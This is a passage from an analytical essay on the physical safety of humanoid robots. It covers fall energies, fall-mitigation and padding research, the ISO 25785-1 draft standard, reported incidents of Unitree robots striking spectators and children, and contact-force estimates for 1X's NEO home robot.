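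Makers also don't scale their robots in proportion. By the same rule, a robot 1.68 m tall would weigh 75 kg, but NEO weighs 30 kg. At 1.8 m the rule gives 93 kg, and Digit 5 weighs well over that, which fits Brooks's remark that larger robots may need disproportionately thick legs. Height sets a minimum mass, but above that minimum makers can choose a lighter robot, and by giving up strength they can roughly halve the energy of the fall.

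Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't derive the distance, but a simple calculation supports it. A 1.7 m robot that falls with its arms stretched out reaches about 2.1 m from its feet, and if it stumbles forward at 1 m/s during the one-second fall, it reaches another metre. His own experience probably influenced the advice too, since he writes that he was once far too close to a Digit when it fell. Few homes have a room where everyone could stay 3 metres from a robot.

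### What the makers answer

A commenter on the essay, who evidently works at Agility, replied that safety standards were already being extended to humanoids and that keeping robots in a fenced cell was normal practice in the meantime. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate of when a robot could leave its cell in an industrial setting. Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative until they are not.

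Agility announced such a robot within a year. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported the launch of Digit 5 on 15 September. When its cameras and other vision-based sensors detect someone, the robot moves away, stands still or sits down (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). In the company's video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

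The company calls this cooperative safety. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs (2025) that in cooperative work a person and a robot share a space but don't handle the same object, while in collaborative work they do. Wise said in May 2025 that no humanoid was cooperatively safe. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says "we have solved it". The claim refers to cooperative safety, the easier of the two kinds, but it still goes beyond what Agility has published. In September 2026 Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, described the robot's main safety computer as part of a safety case that was still being built, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

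A robot sitting on the floor needs no power to stay there and has little height left to fall from, but it has to sit down before anyone comes close enough to be hit. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) lists Digit 5's reach as 2.2 m, so the robot could hit someone about that far away if it toppled with its arms out. If sitting takes 2 seconds and a person approaches at 1.4 m/s, the sensors have to detect them about 5 m away. At a blind corner they can't, and the robot has to freeze, step back or start sitting with someone already within range.

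All of these responses are protective functions, and the robot that relies on them has become heavier. InfoCity lists its mass as 128.8 kg, while an earlier Digit had a mass of about 65 kg. If InfoCity's figure is right, the energy of a fall has about doubled in the model that Agility built to work outside its cell. The extra mass probably comes from stronger legs that can repeatedly lift 23 kg. This may be a reasonable choice in a warehouse with trained staff, but it gives up the protection that robot vacuums get from their low mass.

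Neura Robotics, a German company, is trying to control how its humanoid falls. Its founder, David Reger, says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that if a knee stops responding, the 80 kg 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and otherwise collapses onto itself like an imploding building. If its centre of mass drops from 0.9 m to 0.3 m, the fall releases 470 J. Most of that would go into the floor and the robot's own joints, and only someone at its feet would be in danger. This is a good idea for a failed knee, but a robot that trips at walking speed is already moving horizontally, so it may not collapse in place. Other makers avoid the problem by replacing the legs with a heavy wheeled base.

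### Teaching the robot to fall

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained software to make the Unitree G1, the small humanoid in the table, fall more gently. A small neural network reads the robot's tilt, rotation and joint positions 50 times a second and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a second program takes over from the walking controller and moves the limbs to soften the landing.

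To train the predictor, the researchers simulated 81,920 walks disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, faulty sensor readings or delays. In each walk that ended in a fall, they labelled the first two thirds as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. Leaving the ambiguous part in between out of the training reduced false alarms and gave earlier warnings. The chosen predictor gives 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misjudges 0.06% of stable moments. Labelling a longer stretch as falling raised the warning to 0.70 seconds and the misjudgements to 0.16%.

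Those false alarms would matter in a home, because each one makes a stable robot throw itself on the floor. At 50 checks a second, a 0.06% false-alarm rate would mean over a hundred false alarms an hour. The true rate must be much lower, since the errors came from simulated runs full of disturbances and probably cluster in a few moments. On the real robot, gentle pushes never triggered a fall. But Meng and colleagues report no rate for long, undisturbed operation, which is what an owner would care about.

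The second program learned by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for hard impacts. The mean peak contact force over more than 5,000 simulated falls was as follows.

| What the robot does as it falls | Mean peak contact force (N) |
| --- | --- |
| Walking controller keeps running | 4,036 |
| Holds a fixed upright pose | 3,132 |
| Joints go limp but resist movement | 3,138 |
| SafeFall | 1,279 |

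SafeFall's 68.3% reduction in peak force is relative to a walking controller that keeps trying to balance until the robot hits the floor. Relative to limp joints, the reduction is 59%. The first and third rows are also relevant to the reader's suggestion to Brooks that a falling robot should switch off its motors. Letting the joints go limp reduces the peak force by 22% compared with the walking controller, so the suggestion has some merit, but most of the force remains, as Brooks said it would.

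On the real robot, the researchers measured impulse, which is force added up over time, and found it was 22% lower than with limp joints. That is close to the 18% reduction their simulation gave for impulse, but far below 68%. Some gap is inevitable, because a soft landing spreads the same momentum over a longer time. The measured impulses of 286 and 367 N·s also look too high, since a 35 kg rod 1.3 m tall has a momentum of about 110 N·s when it lands.

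The larger problem for anyone nearby is that the program was trained to protect the robot. Training penalized hitting the floor with the head or hands a thousand times as much as hitting it with the shins or shoulders, and it penalized the torso, thighs and elbows only half as much as the shins and shoulders. The robot therefore learned to twist in the air and land on its hardest parts, so a person underneath would be hit by the torso or an elbow. SafeFall also has no camera or other sensor for its surroundings, so it can't detect people or steer the fall away from them. It works only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs.

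### Padding

In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered the PM01 with pads of a material that is soft when pressed slowly but stiffens within a millisecond of a blow. Some of the researchers work for EngineAI, which makes the robot. They first dropped 5 kg from 1 m onto a bare force sensor, and the force peaked at 86.8 kN. A 6 mm pad reduced the peak to 25.8 kN, and a 12 mm pad reduced it to 11.2 kN.

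They then simulated 1,300 falls to find where the robot hits the floor, and padded the places that took the most force, mainly the outer limbs, hips and sides of the torso. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without pads, but with them it got through more than thirty, and also survived long flights of stairs and a drop from 3 m.

Two of the study's tests come closer to measuring harm to what the robot hits. When the robot was pushed over onto a pressure-sensitive film, the pads cut the highest pressure under its torso from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa. When its arm struck a punching bag, they cut the peak from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa. One MPa is 100 N/cm², so the padded arm still produced 800 N/cm², over three times the limit of 240 N/cm² for a blow to the breastbone. This comparison is rough, because the study doesn't give the arm's speed and a punching bag differs from a ribcage.

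Pads this thin can't make a fall gentle. Even an ideal pad that pushed back with a constant 280 N, the chest's limit, through its full 18 mm thickness would absorb only 5 J. Absorbing the 78 J from the chest example at that force would take 28 cm. An airbag can be that thick, but Wang and colleagues object that airbags are expensive, work only once and protect only some directions. Thin pads are still useful because they cover edges that could otherwise cut someone or break a bone at low energy.

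### Whether anyone has measured the person

Neither of these projects measured what a fall does to a person, and there seems to be no published study in which a full-size humanoid fell on a crash-test dummy or a simulated human body. The closest work on robots dates from the late 2000s, when Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center drove robot arms into dummies at up to 2 m/s. They found that even a very heavy arm was unlikely to cause a life-threatening injury to a head that was free to move, but a trapped head was in much more danger. In the rod model, the head of a 1.7 m humanoid passes 2 m/s after the robot tips only about 23 degrees, and the falling robot would trap a person on the floor beneath it.

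Car safety research offers a better match. In the early 1970s Charles Kroell, Alan Nahum and colleagues struck the chests of cadavers with a flat impactor of about 23 kg at speeds of up to about 7 m/s. The 60 kg robot has an effective mass of 20 kg at its head and lands at 7.1 m/s, which is close to the fastest of these impacts. At the higher speeds the impactor commonly broke many ribs. The cadavers sat with nothing behind their backs, so they could recoil, unlike someone lying on the floor. However, most of them were elderly, so the tests may overstate the injury to a younger person, and a robot's shoulder might spread the load more or less than the impactor did.

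Furniture tip-overs are the closest substitute for field data on falling humanoids. A chest of drawers 1.2 m tall with a mass of 45 kg releases about 265 J when it falls over, about as much as the lighter robots in the table. CPSC has recorded several hundred deaths of American children under falling furniture and televisions since 2000. Children climb on drawers and pull them over, which makes those accidents more likely than a robot's fall, but a robot can also fall while walking around the room.

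Falls are also prominent in early accident data. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types, and the most common is a fall onto a person, with 18 events. These are counts of recorded events, so they don't measure how often robots fall on people per hour of use. In the summer of 2026, makers told Mint that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt, though several humanoids had struck people in public by then.

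### The standard for robots that balance

Three existing ISO standards don't fully cover factory robots that have to balance, according to MTA (2025), a British trade association's notice of a proposed new standard. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

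ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers dynamically stable robots that move around industrial sites, including four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the US trade body A3, who works on the standard, says it uses this definition because the industry couldn't agree on what a humanoid is, whereas everyone can tell whether a machine falls over when it loses power.

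The standard covers only industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access. It explicitly excludes household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that someone steered by remote control all day would fall outside the standard even in a warehouse. A second part, on installing these robots, is to follow.

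Franklin calls the project's 36-month timetable fast for a standard, but the industry moves faster. Members approved the project in May 2025, and ISO (2025) lists a working draft from 21 June that year. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft, which is stage 30 (publication is stage 60). TecnoAndroid reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it and that ISO's member countries would vote later. ZDNet Korea reports that publication is planned for about May 2028 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Much of the expertise comes from manufacturers. According to Tech Briefs, the project leader works for Agility, and another leader of the US delegation works for Boston Dynamics, which also makes humanoids. These manufacturers know the machines well, and they will have to sell robots under the rules they help write.

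An IEEE study group did some of the groundwork, spending 18 months on the gaps in existing standards and producing a roadmap instead of a standard. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a summary by Prather, a director of the standards body ASTM International, lists stability as the main safety concern and divides the remaining work in two. ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST would define how to measure stability, and ISO and its American counterpart would specify how a robot must behave when it starts to lose stability. The first task has to come early, because a rule that a robot must fall safely can't be enforced until there is a test for it. Neither SafeFall's contact forces nor the PM01's pressure films would work as that test unless someone put a model of a person under the robot.

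Agility Robotics plans to give its first customers Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, about a year before the standard is due. Makers of home robots have the service robot standard, ISO 13482, but Prather judges that no current standard fully addresses the risks of active balance. Agility plans to enter homes last, after factories, shops and hospitals, because it says that showing a humanoid is safe there will take far more advanced technology and more evidence.

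## Humanoids that struck people in public, 2025 and 2026

Agility keeps Digit behind barriers, but other makers' humanoids already dance and fight in shopping malls, parks and museums, often within reach of the audience. Unitree, a Chinese company, made many of the robots in the reported accidents. Its H1 is 1.8 m tall and weighs 47 kg, according to Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward*. Its G1, the robot from the SafeFall study, weighs 35 kg. The evidence consists mostly of short videos and statements by operators, parents and the manufacturer, so the cause of an accident is often uncertain.

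### An H1 at a festival and a robot on a hook

At a Spring Festival event in Tianjin in February 2025, an H1 in traditional dress staggered towards a visitor who had reached out a hand. The spectators stood behind a barricade, and staff pulled the robot back before it injured anyone. OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* dates the event to 6 February, while Asia Business Daily gives 9 February.

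Unitree blamed a program setting or a sensor error. Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival* mentions another explanation, that the robot had stumbled and was recovering its balance. A fault and a stumble would look much the same on video, because a humanoid that tips forward has to step forward quickly, even if someone is standing there. Unitree can correct a setting, but a stumble would be harder to prevent, because any robot that balances on two legs needs room to catch itself.

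The H1 has 46 J of kinetic energy at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s and 256 J at its top speed of 3.3 m/s. If it had toppled, the fall would have released about 415 J.

The second case comes from a security-camera video that circulated in spring 2025. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a robot hanging from a hook by its head while two technicians work at a computer nearby. Several seconds after one of them enters a command, the robot raises its arms and thrashes towards them. They turn it around and switch it off before it hurts them. People usually identify the robot as an H1, but Infobae gives no model, date or cause.

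One plausible cause is a balance program running while the feet were off the floor. Such a program corrects a tilt by pushing the feet against the ground. In the air, pushing doesn't correct the tilt, so the program may command larger and larger movements. The hook did make the off switch safe to use, because a hanging robot can't fall when it loses power.

### Blows to children

The worst injury reported so far happened on 12 November 2025, when a kindergarten group visited the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The children stood in a circle around a humanoid, which took two steps forward, turned and kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth, knocking out four of her teeth. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the *Yangtse Evening Post*'s online service, gives the fullest account.

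She lost one front tooth at once and another soon after. Two more baby teeth came out during treatment because the blow had damaged her gums. A doctor closed the cut in her lip with three stitches. By August 2026 she had received five laser treatments for the scar, and doctors could not yet say whether her adult teeth would come through normally.

The museum said its contractor's operator had misjudged the safe distance and that the robot was still in a training phase. The family replied that there had been no barrier, no warning line and nobody watching the children, and that nobody had shown them the operator's training records. In China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the contractor confirmed that Unitree had made the robot but did not name the model, so the robot's mass is unknown.

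The better-known kick happened on 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang. A G1 in a blue wig was moving forwards as it punched and kicked, and it kicked a boy of about six in the stomach, according to 星岛头条's *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026). He doubled over in pain, but his parent later said he was fine.

Most accounts of this case go back to one newspaper, Dahe Daily. When its reporter asked the park for an explanation, the park hung up. 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) adds that the park's manager was operating the robot and that there was no cordon around it. The park responded with a video of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its kung fu master. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) describes the robot as "likely" a G1 and lists the cause as unknown.

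A cordon did not prevent a similar accident at a mall in Linyi in March 2026. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) reports that staff repeatedly warned the crowd away from four performing humanoids, but a boy climbed over the cordon and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts sequence. The rental company said the robot could not stop a routine promptly once it had received the command. This is partly because a robot stands on one foot halfway through a kick, so it needs a controlled way out of every pose to stop without falling.

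On 21 March, at a show in Shaanxi, a Unitree robot swung its arms as it approached the audience and hit a young boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). Infobae describes what is probably the same accident, identifies the robot as a G1, and says its arm also grazed a second child.

### Blows to adults

Early in 2026, a G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. It thrashed its limbs on the ground and gave a man a bloody nose, according to Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child*, which doesn't give the place or date. The accident fits Brooks's warning about the legs of a falling robot, but it should be among the easier ones to prevent. A robot lying on the floor can't fall any further, so a program that detects this position could safely cut the power.

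In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its programmed path and knocked down and bruised an older person in the front row. China Newsweek reported the incident without naming the maker.

The people running the robots are at risk too. In December 2025 a G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer, hurting him, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-written summary. At another demonstration in China, the operator stood within the robot's reach, and it kicked the remote control out of their hands. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports no injuries, but for a few seconds the operator had no way to stop the robot and protect others.

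On 8 October 2026 the streamer Westcol tested a humanoid live in Medellín, Colombia. Its arm hit the back of his head during a preset dance and knocked him over, though he was not seriously hurt. The robot later kicked in a glass cabinet and fell. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) calls it a G1, but gives a height of about 1.7 m and a price of over $100,000, neither of which matches a G1. Westcol called it a T800, a full-size humanoid from EngineAI. He may have been right, and if so, this is one of the few reported blows from a full-size humanoid.

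### Envelope, control or energy

The table asks of each accident whether a barrier was in place and whether the robot did what its operator or program had commanded.

| Case | Barrier | Did the robot follow its commands? | Reported harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tianjin, Feb 2025 | Barricade | Probably not | None |
| Robot on a hook, spring 2025 | None | No | None |
| Xiangyang, Nov 2025 | None | Yes, by the museum's account | Four teeth lost, three stitches, scar |
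| Engineer, Dec 2025 | Not reported | Unclear | Pain |
| Chengdu, Feb 2026 | None | No | Bruising |
| Fallen G1, early 2026 | Not reported | No | Bloody nose |
| Linyi, March 2026 | Cordon | Yes | Injury, no details |
| Shaanxi, March 2026 | Not reported | Unclear | Blow to the face, no details |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | None | Probably | Pain |
| Medellín, Oct 2026 | None | Yes, when the arm hit him | Knocked down |

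Better control would have prevented some of these accidents, but in several the robot performed its routine correctly with a person in the way. The routine required an empty space, but nothing kept people out or checked that the space was clear. The calculation that supports keeping people about 3 m from a 1.7 m robot gives about 2.5 m for a G1. A robot that moves forward as it performs, as in Urumqi and Xiangyang, needs more room.

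Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, recommends hard barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, because children run about and crowds block a robot's sensors. He also says many shows don't reduce the robot's torque or range of motion, because a gentler performance is less impressive. Homes can't have such barriers, so safety there would depend much more on limiting torque and speed.

### What a 35 kg robot can do

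None of the reports gives the speed of a kick, but a rough calculation shows that a G1's kick has enough energy to cause the injuries in Xiangyang. If the robot's leg is 0.65 m long and swings at about 8 radians per second, its foot moves at about 5 m/s. With an effective mass of 2 kg, the foot has about 25 J of kinetic energy, roughly 140 times as much as a moving robot vacuum.

With the same values for the face and head as in the vacuum example, the reduced mass is 2 × 4.4 / 6.4 = 1.4 kg, and the peak force is

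5 × √(75,000 × 1.375) = 1,600 N

That force is about 25 times the 65 N limit for the face and well above the 660 N that Nahum's group gave as the tolerance of an adult's upper jaw. The foot would reach 660 N at 2.1 m/s. To stay within the 65 N limit, it would have to move at 0.2 m/s or slower.

The G1 is much less dangerous when it pushes slowly, even though its joints can produce up to 120 N·m of torque, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree*. Suppose it stands upright with its centre of mass 10 cm in front of its heels and pushes horizontally at a height of 0.6 m. It will tip itself backwards at

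343 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 57 N

which is below the limit for the face. By leaning forwards it could push harder, but in general its balance limits a slow push in the way that wheel slip limits a vacuum's. A kick doesn't have this limit, because the moving foot supplies the force. So a cap on limb speed would remove much of the danger from a G1's arms and legs.

Small humanoids can therefore injure people, but the reports better support the claim that they seldom do so severely, since most of the reported victims suffered pain or bruising. Xiangyang is an exception. The girl struck there lost four teeth and was left with a scar on her face, which "minor" describes poorly. She had already been in treatment for months when makers said that they knew of no serious injuries.

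Small size also creates hazards. A robot 1.3 m tall kicks at about the height of an adult's hip or a five-year-old's face. People may be less careful about letting children near a robot because it is small. China Newsweek's article mentions a wedding company that rented small robots to serve as flower children.

None of these cases involved a whole G1 landing on somebody, so we can learn little from them about the worst harm the robot could do. Such a fall would release about 220 J, nearly nine times the energy of the kick.

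Robots used in shows are also getting stronger. In October 2026 Unitree introduced the H2-X, a humanoid for security and rescue work, with footage of it kicking in a car door. Mint reports that it stumbled during a side flip in Hangzhou the next day and that part of its leg came off.

### The 126 events

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* offers something closer to statistics. Its author, He Wen of Indiana State University, took 48 of the 126 events from peer-reviewed publications, 15 from industrial demonstration reports and 63 from online videos. Wen chose videos that showed both the robot and the people near it clearly, and excluded staged or purely promotional ones. Wen and a hired annotator then labelled every event separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

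Falls onto a person are the most common of the twelve types, with 18 events (14.3%). Another 15 events (11.9%) are strikes from an arm or the torso, and 10 (7.9%) involve a swinging leg. Strikes from moving limbs and torsos therefore outnumber falls 25 to 18, which fits the cases from public shows.

These shares cover only events that people filmed or wrote about. A fall makes a more striking video than a pinched finger, and laboratories are more likely to publish failures that their new methods prevent. Even if the events were a random sample, the true share of falls could be between about 8% and 20%, so either of the two leading types could be the more common.

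The types also overlap, because some are outcomes and others are causes. If a power fault makes a robot fall on someone, the event could count as a fall onto a person or as a control or power fault. Eight of the events are startle reactions, which can do harm without contact. An elderly woman in Macao went to hospital after a robot startled her, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

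The events also come from industrial tasks such as assembly and handing over tools, rather than from shows with children in the front row. Wen mentions Atlas, Digit, Apollo, HRP-5P and TALOS, but no Unitree robot.

Wen found that in about 73% of the accidents, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Someone holding a remote control could barely react in that time, so a program would have to react instead.

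Wen proposes a formula for such a program:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of different warning signs, q is how often they have occurred in a short period, and a, b and c are constants. With Wen's constants, the formula gives an accident probability of 0.12 after one sign, 0.46 after two and 0.81 after three. These aren't measured probabilities, because Wen recorded only warning signs that led to a hazard, so the data don't show how many slips ended harmlessly. If a robot slips a thousand times for every fall, the probability of an accident after one slip is far below 0.12. Wen tested the idea only in a simulated fall and presents it as a proof of concept.

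### Why there is no injury rate

It isn't possible to calculate an injury rate for humanoids, because there is no count of injuries and no measure of exposure, such as the hours that robots spend near people. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but shipments don't measure exposure, because some of these robots work in laboratories and others perform every weekend.

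Uncertainty about how long humanoids spend near spectators is enough on its own to make the rate of reported blows very uncertain. The table lists six people hit by humanoids in 2026. If, for illustration, 5,500 robots were in use and each spent 10 hours a year near spectators, there would be about one reported blow per 9,000 hours. At 500 hours each, there would be about one per 460,000 hours.

The count of injuries is just as unreliable. The Xiangyang case drew wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after the kick, while the family was disputing compensation. In Urumqi, the evidence came from other parents, and 林, in *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, quotes the boy's parent as doubting that the park would have admitted the incident without it. A former operator told 胡 that colleagues' robots had bumped into children during performances. Newspapers seldom report accidents like these.

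A lawyer in 胡's article points out that after a car accident the police issue a finding on who was at fault, while someone hurt by a robot usually has to go to court. Insurers have almost no claims to base their prices on. Operators need no licence, and one said that a quick learner can master the common models in an hour or two. The research firm iiMedia put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to exceed 10 billion in 2026.

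Beijing's economic development zone has begun a trial in which officials approve and supervise commercial robot performances. Safety staff are on site, and an electronic fence keeps the robots within the performance area. If officials also recorded the hours performed and every contact between a robot and a spectator, the trial could produce the first real injury rate for humanoids in public.

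## 1X NEO: a humanoid built to be light and soft

A family home has no electronic fence or safety staff, so a humanoid working there has to be safe to bump into. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, designed its home robot NEO with this in mind. When the company was still called Halodi, its founder, Bernt Børnich, told Ansys that people can bump into a colleague in a hallway without harm because their movements carry little energy, and that he wanted robots to move the same way. NEO is the best available test of whether an adult-height humanoid can keep the protection that robot vacuums get from being light, slow and weak.

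### What 1X says NEO can do

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) give NEO's mass as 30 kg in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*. Figure 02 weighs 70 kg, according to The Robot Report. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. The values in the table come from 1X's product page, *NEO*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Property | 1X's figure | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 1.68 m | Reaches head height |
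| Mass | 30 kg | 294 N on one foot while walking |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
| Top running speed | 6.2 m/s | 577 J |
| Top hand speed | 8.0 m/s | 64 J, if the hand's effective mass is 2 kg |
| Arm payload | 8 kg | 80 N to hold it up |
| Carrying | 25 kg | 245 N |
| Lifting | 70 kg | 690 N |

NEO is light for its height, but it is not slow or weak. Even at walking speed, it has about 160 times the kinetic energy of a robot vacuum. At top speed, it has more kinetic energy than a 60 kg humanoid releases in a fall.

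The figures for NEO's mass and running speed have also risen since 1X first showed the robot. The Robot Report wrote that the company was aiming for 25 kg in 2024. heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* gave a walking speed of 4 km/h and a running speed of 12 km/h, or 3.3 m/s. The running speed has nearly doubled since then, which multiplies the kinetic energy by about 3.5.

NEO probably won't move at running speed in a home. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes it as moving slowly. But if the hardware can reach 6.2 m/s, only software keeps it slow, unless 1X limits the motors of the robots it sells.

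### Tendons and low gearing

NEO's motors pull on cords called tendons, as muscles do, so the motors can sit further from the end of the limb. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) explains that the finger motors are in the forearm. This makes the fingers light but adds the motors' weight to the forearm.

The same article gives gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the hands and wrists, compared with the 100:1 and 200:1 common in other robot hands. With the same motor, moving from 100:1 to 10:1 would cut the motor's inertia at the joint a hundredfold. In the worked example in *Motor Physics*, a lever that hits something at a fixed speed releases 15,000 J at 100:1 and 150 J at 10:1. The wheels in that example are far heavier than the motors in a robot arm, so only the ratio between the two figures applies here.

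The real gain is smaller because a motor with a tenth of the gearing has to produce ten times the torque. A ring-shaped rotor of fixed length needs about three times the radius for that, which gives it about 30 times the inertia, so the inertia at the joint falls only threefold. To do better, a maker needs motors that produce unusually high torque for their size, which may be why Jang and colleagues stress that NEO's motors have the highest torque density on earth. 1X doesn't give gear ratios for the shoulders, hips and knees, the joints that matter most in a hard blow.

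Low gearing also lets a limb give way when someone pushes it. In a highly geared joint, friction stops the push before it reaches the motor. In NEO's fingers, the push travels back along the tendon and turns the motor. 1X's videos show the fingers yielding to a hammer and a closing drawer. The company rates NEO as 95% backdrivable but doesn't say what the percentage measures.

Part of this protection is inherently safe design, because a light arm with little friction is easy to push aside even when the power is off. When the power is on, how far the arm gives way depends on its program. An arm programmed to hold its position against any push will resist with all the torque its motors have.

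### Walking into someone

Suppose that NEO walks into an adult's chest at 1.4 m/s. In the two-mass model of ISO/TS 15066, with the robot's whole mass behind the blow, the reduced mass is 30 × 40 / 70 = 17.1 kg and the peak force is

1.4 × √(25,000 × 17.1) = 920 N

This force is more than three times the 280 N limit. A 60 kg humanoid at the same speed would produce about 1,080 N, so halving the robot's mass reduces the force by only 15% if the person is free to move. With the person's back against a wall, the forces are 1,210 N for NEO and 1,710 N for the heavier robot, so low mass helps more in the more dangerous case.

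Softness could make a bigger difference. 1X wraps NEO's hardware in a springy polymer lattice under a knitted suit, but it doesn't publish the lattice's stiffness or thickness. If the lattice's stiffness is 10 N/mm, the padding and chest have a combined stiffness of 7.1 N/mm, and the force falls from 920 N to 490 N. But the padding would have to compress by 49 mm, which is a lot for a slim robot. The table compares this ideal padding with padding that can compress by only 20 mm.

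| Contact with an adult's chest | No padding (N) | 20 mm of travel (N) | Unlimited travel (N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole robot at 1.4 m/s, person free to move | 920 | 860 | 490 |
| Whole robot at 1.4 m/s, person against a wall | 1,210 | 1,170 | 650 |
| Whole robot at 0.5 m/s, person free to move | 330 | 175 | 175 |
| Arm alone at 1 m/s, effective mass 2 kg | 220 | 120 | 120 |

Thin padding does almost nothing at walking speed, because the impact flattens it before it has absorbed much of the energy. At 0.5 m/s it halves the force and brings NEO within the limit. With 20 mm of travel, NEO could walk into a chest at up to 0.65 m/s without exceeding 280 N. At that speed it would cross a 4 m room in about six seconds instead of three, which matters little for a robot that folds laundry. The Fraunhofer volunteers felt pain in the chest at around 110 N, so even the slower bump might hurt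 a little.

An arm moving alone does better because much less mass is behind it. The padding also works well for slow contact with the face. The 65 N limit allows an unpadded hand with an effective mass of 2 kg to move at only 0.2 m/s. The same padding raises that to 0.6 m/s and has to compress by only 6.5 mm.

### What a HIC below 250 means

The only injury figure on 1X's product page is "HIC <250". HIC is the head injury criterion, an index from car-crash testing. If ā is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, then

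HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

for whichever interval gives the highest result. US car-safety rules allow up to 700 for a dummy of an average man, so 250 sounds reassuring.

A robot can score well on this index and still hit very hard. In the two-mass model, a bare hand with an effective mass of 2 kg that strikes a forehead at NEO's top hand speed of 8 m/s produces a peak force of about 3,600 N. The blow lasts 9.5 milliseconds, the head's acceleration peaks at 84 times gravity, and the HIC is about 256. This HIC is almost exactly 1X's figure, although the company may have obtained it differently. The force is 28 times the forehead's 130 N limit. It is close to the fracture tolerance that Nahum's group gave for the forehead and well above the one for the side of the skull.

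HIC measures how violently the head moves, so it doesn't measure the risk of cuts, broken cheekbones or squeezing. 1X doesn't say which part of the robot hit the test head, how fast it was moving, or whether the figure covers a fall by the robot, which releases about 250 J.

### Pressing and squeezing

Low mass softens a blow but does little to limit the force of slow pressing, which comes from the motors. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* explains that the tendons limit how much force the robot can accidentally exert. That is a fair description of a collision, but the motors of a robot that can lift 70 kg can clearly pull hard on its tendons.

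NEO's balance does limit some pushes. If it stands upright with its centre of mass 10 cm in front of its heels and pushes horizontally at a height of 1.1 m, it tips backwards at

294 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 27 N

which is well below the limit for the face. But this limit disappears when the robot has a kitchen counter behind it, when it presses downwards, or when it squeezes something between its two arms.

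An arm that can hold 8 kg can press down with more than 80 N. If the arm's own weight counts as 20 N at the hand, the motors must be able to supply 100 N to lift the load. When they push down instead, the arm's weight adds to their force, for a total of 120 N. That exceeds the 65 N limit for a face and is just under the 140 N limit for squeezing a chest.

How hard the arm can push also depends on its pose. An elbow that can hold 8 kg at the end of a 0.3 m forearm produces about 24 N·m. If the upper arm is equally long and the elbow is bent at a right angle, that torque pushes the hand away from the shoulder with about 110 N. Within 10 degrees of straight, the force exceeds 900 N. To push a person that hard, the robot would need something solid behind it and the person would have to be trapped, but both could happen in a narrow kitchen.

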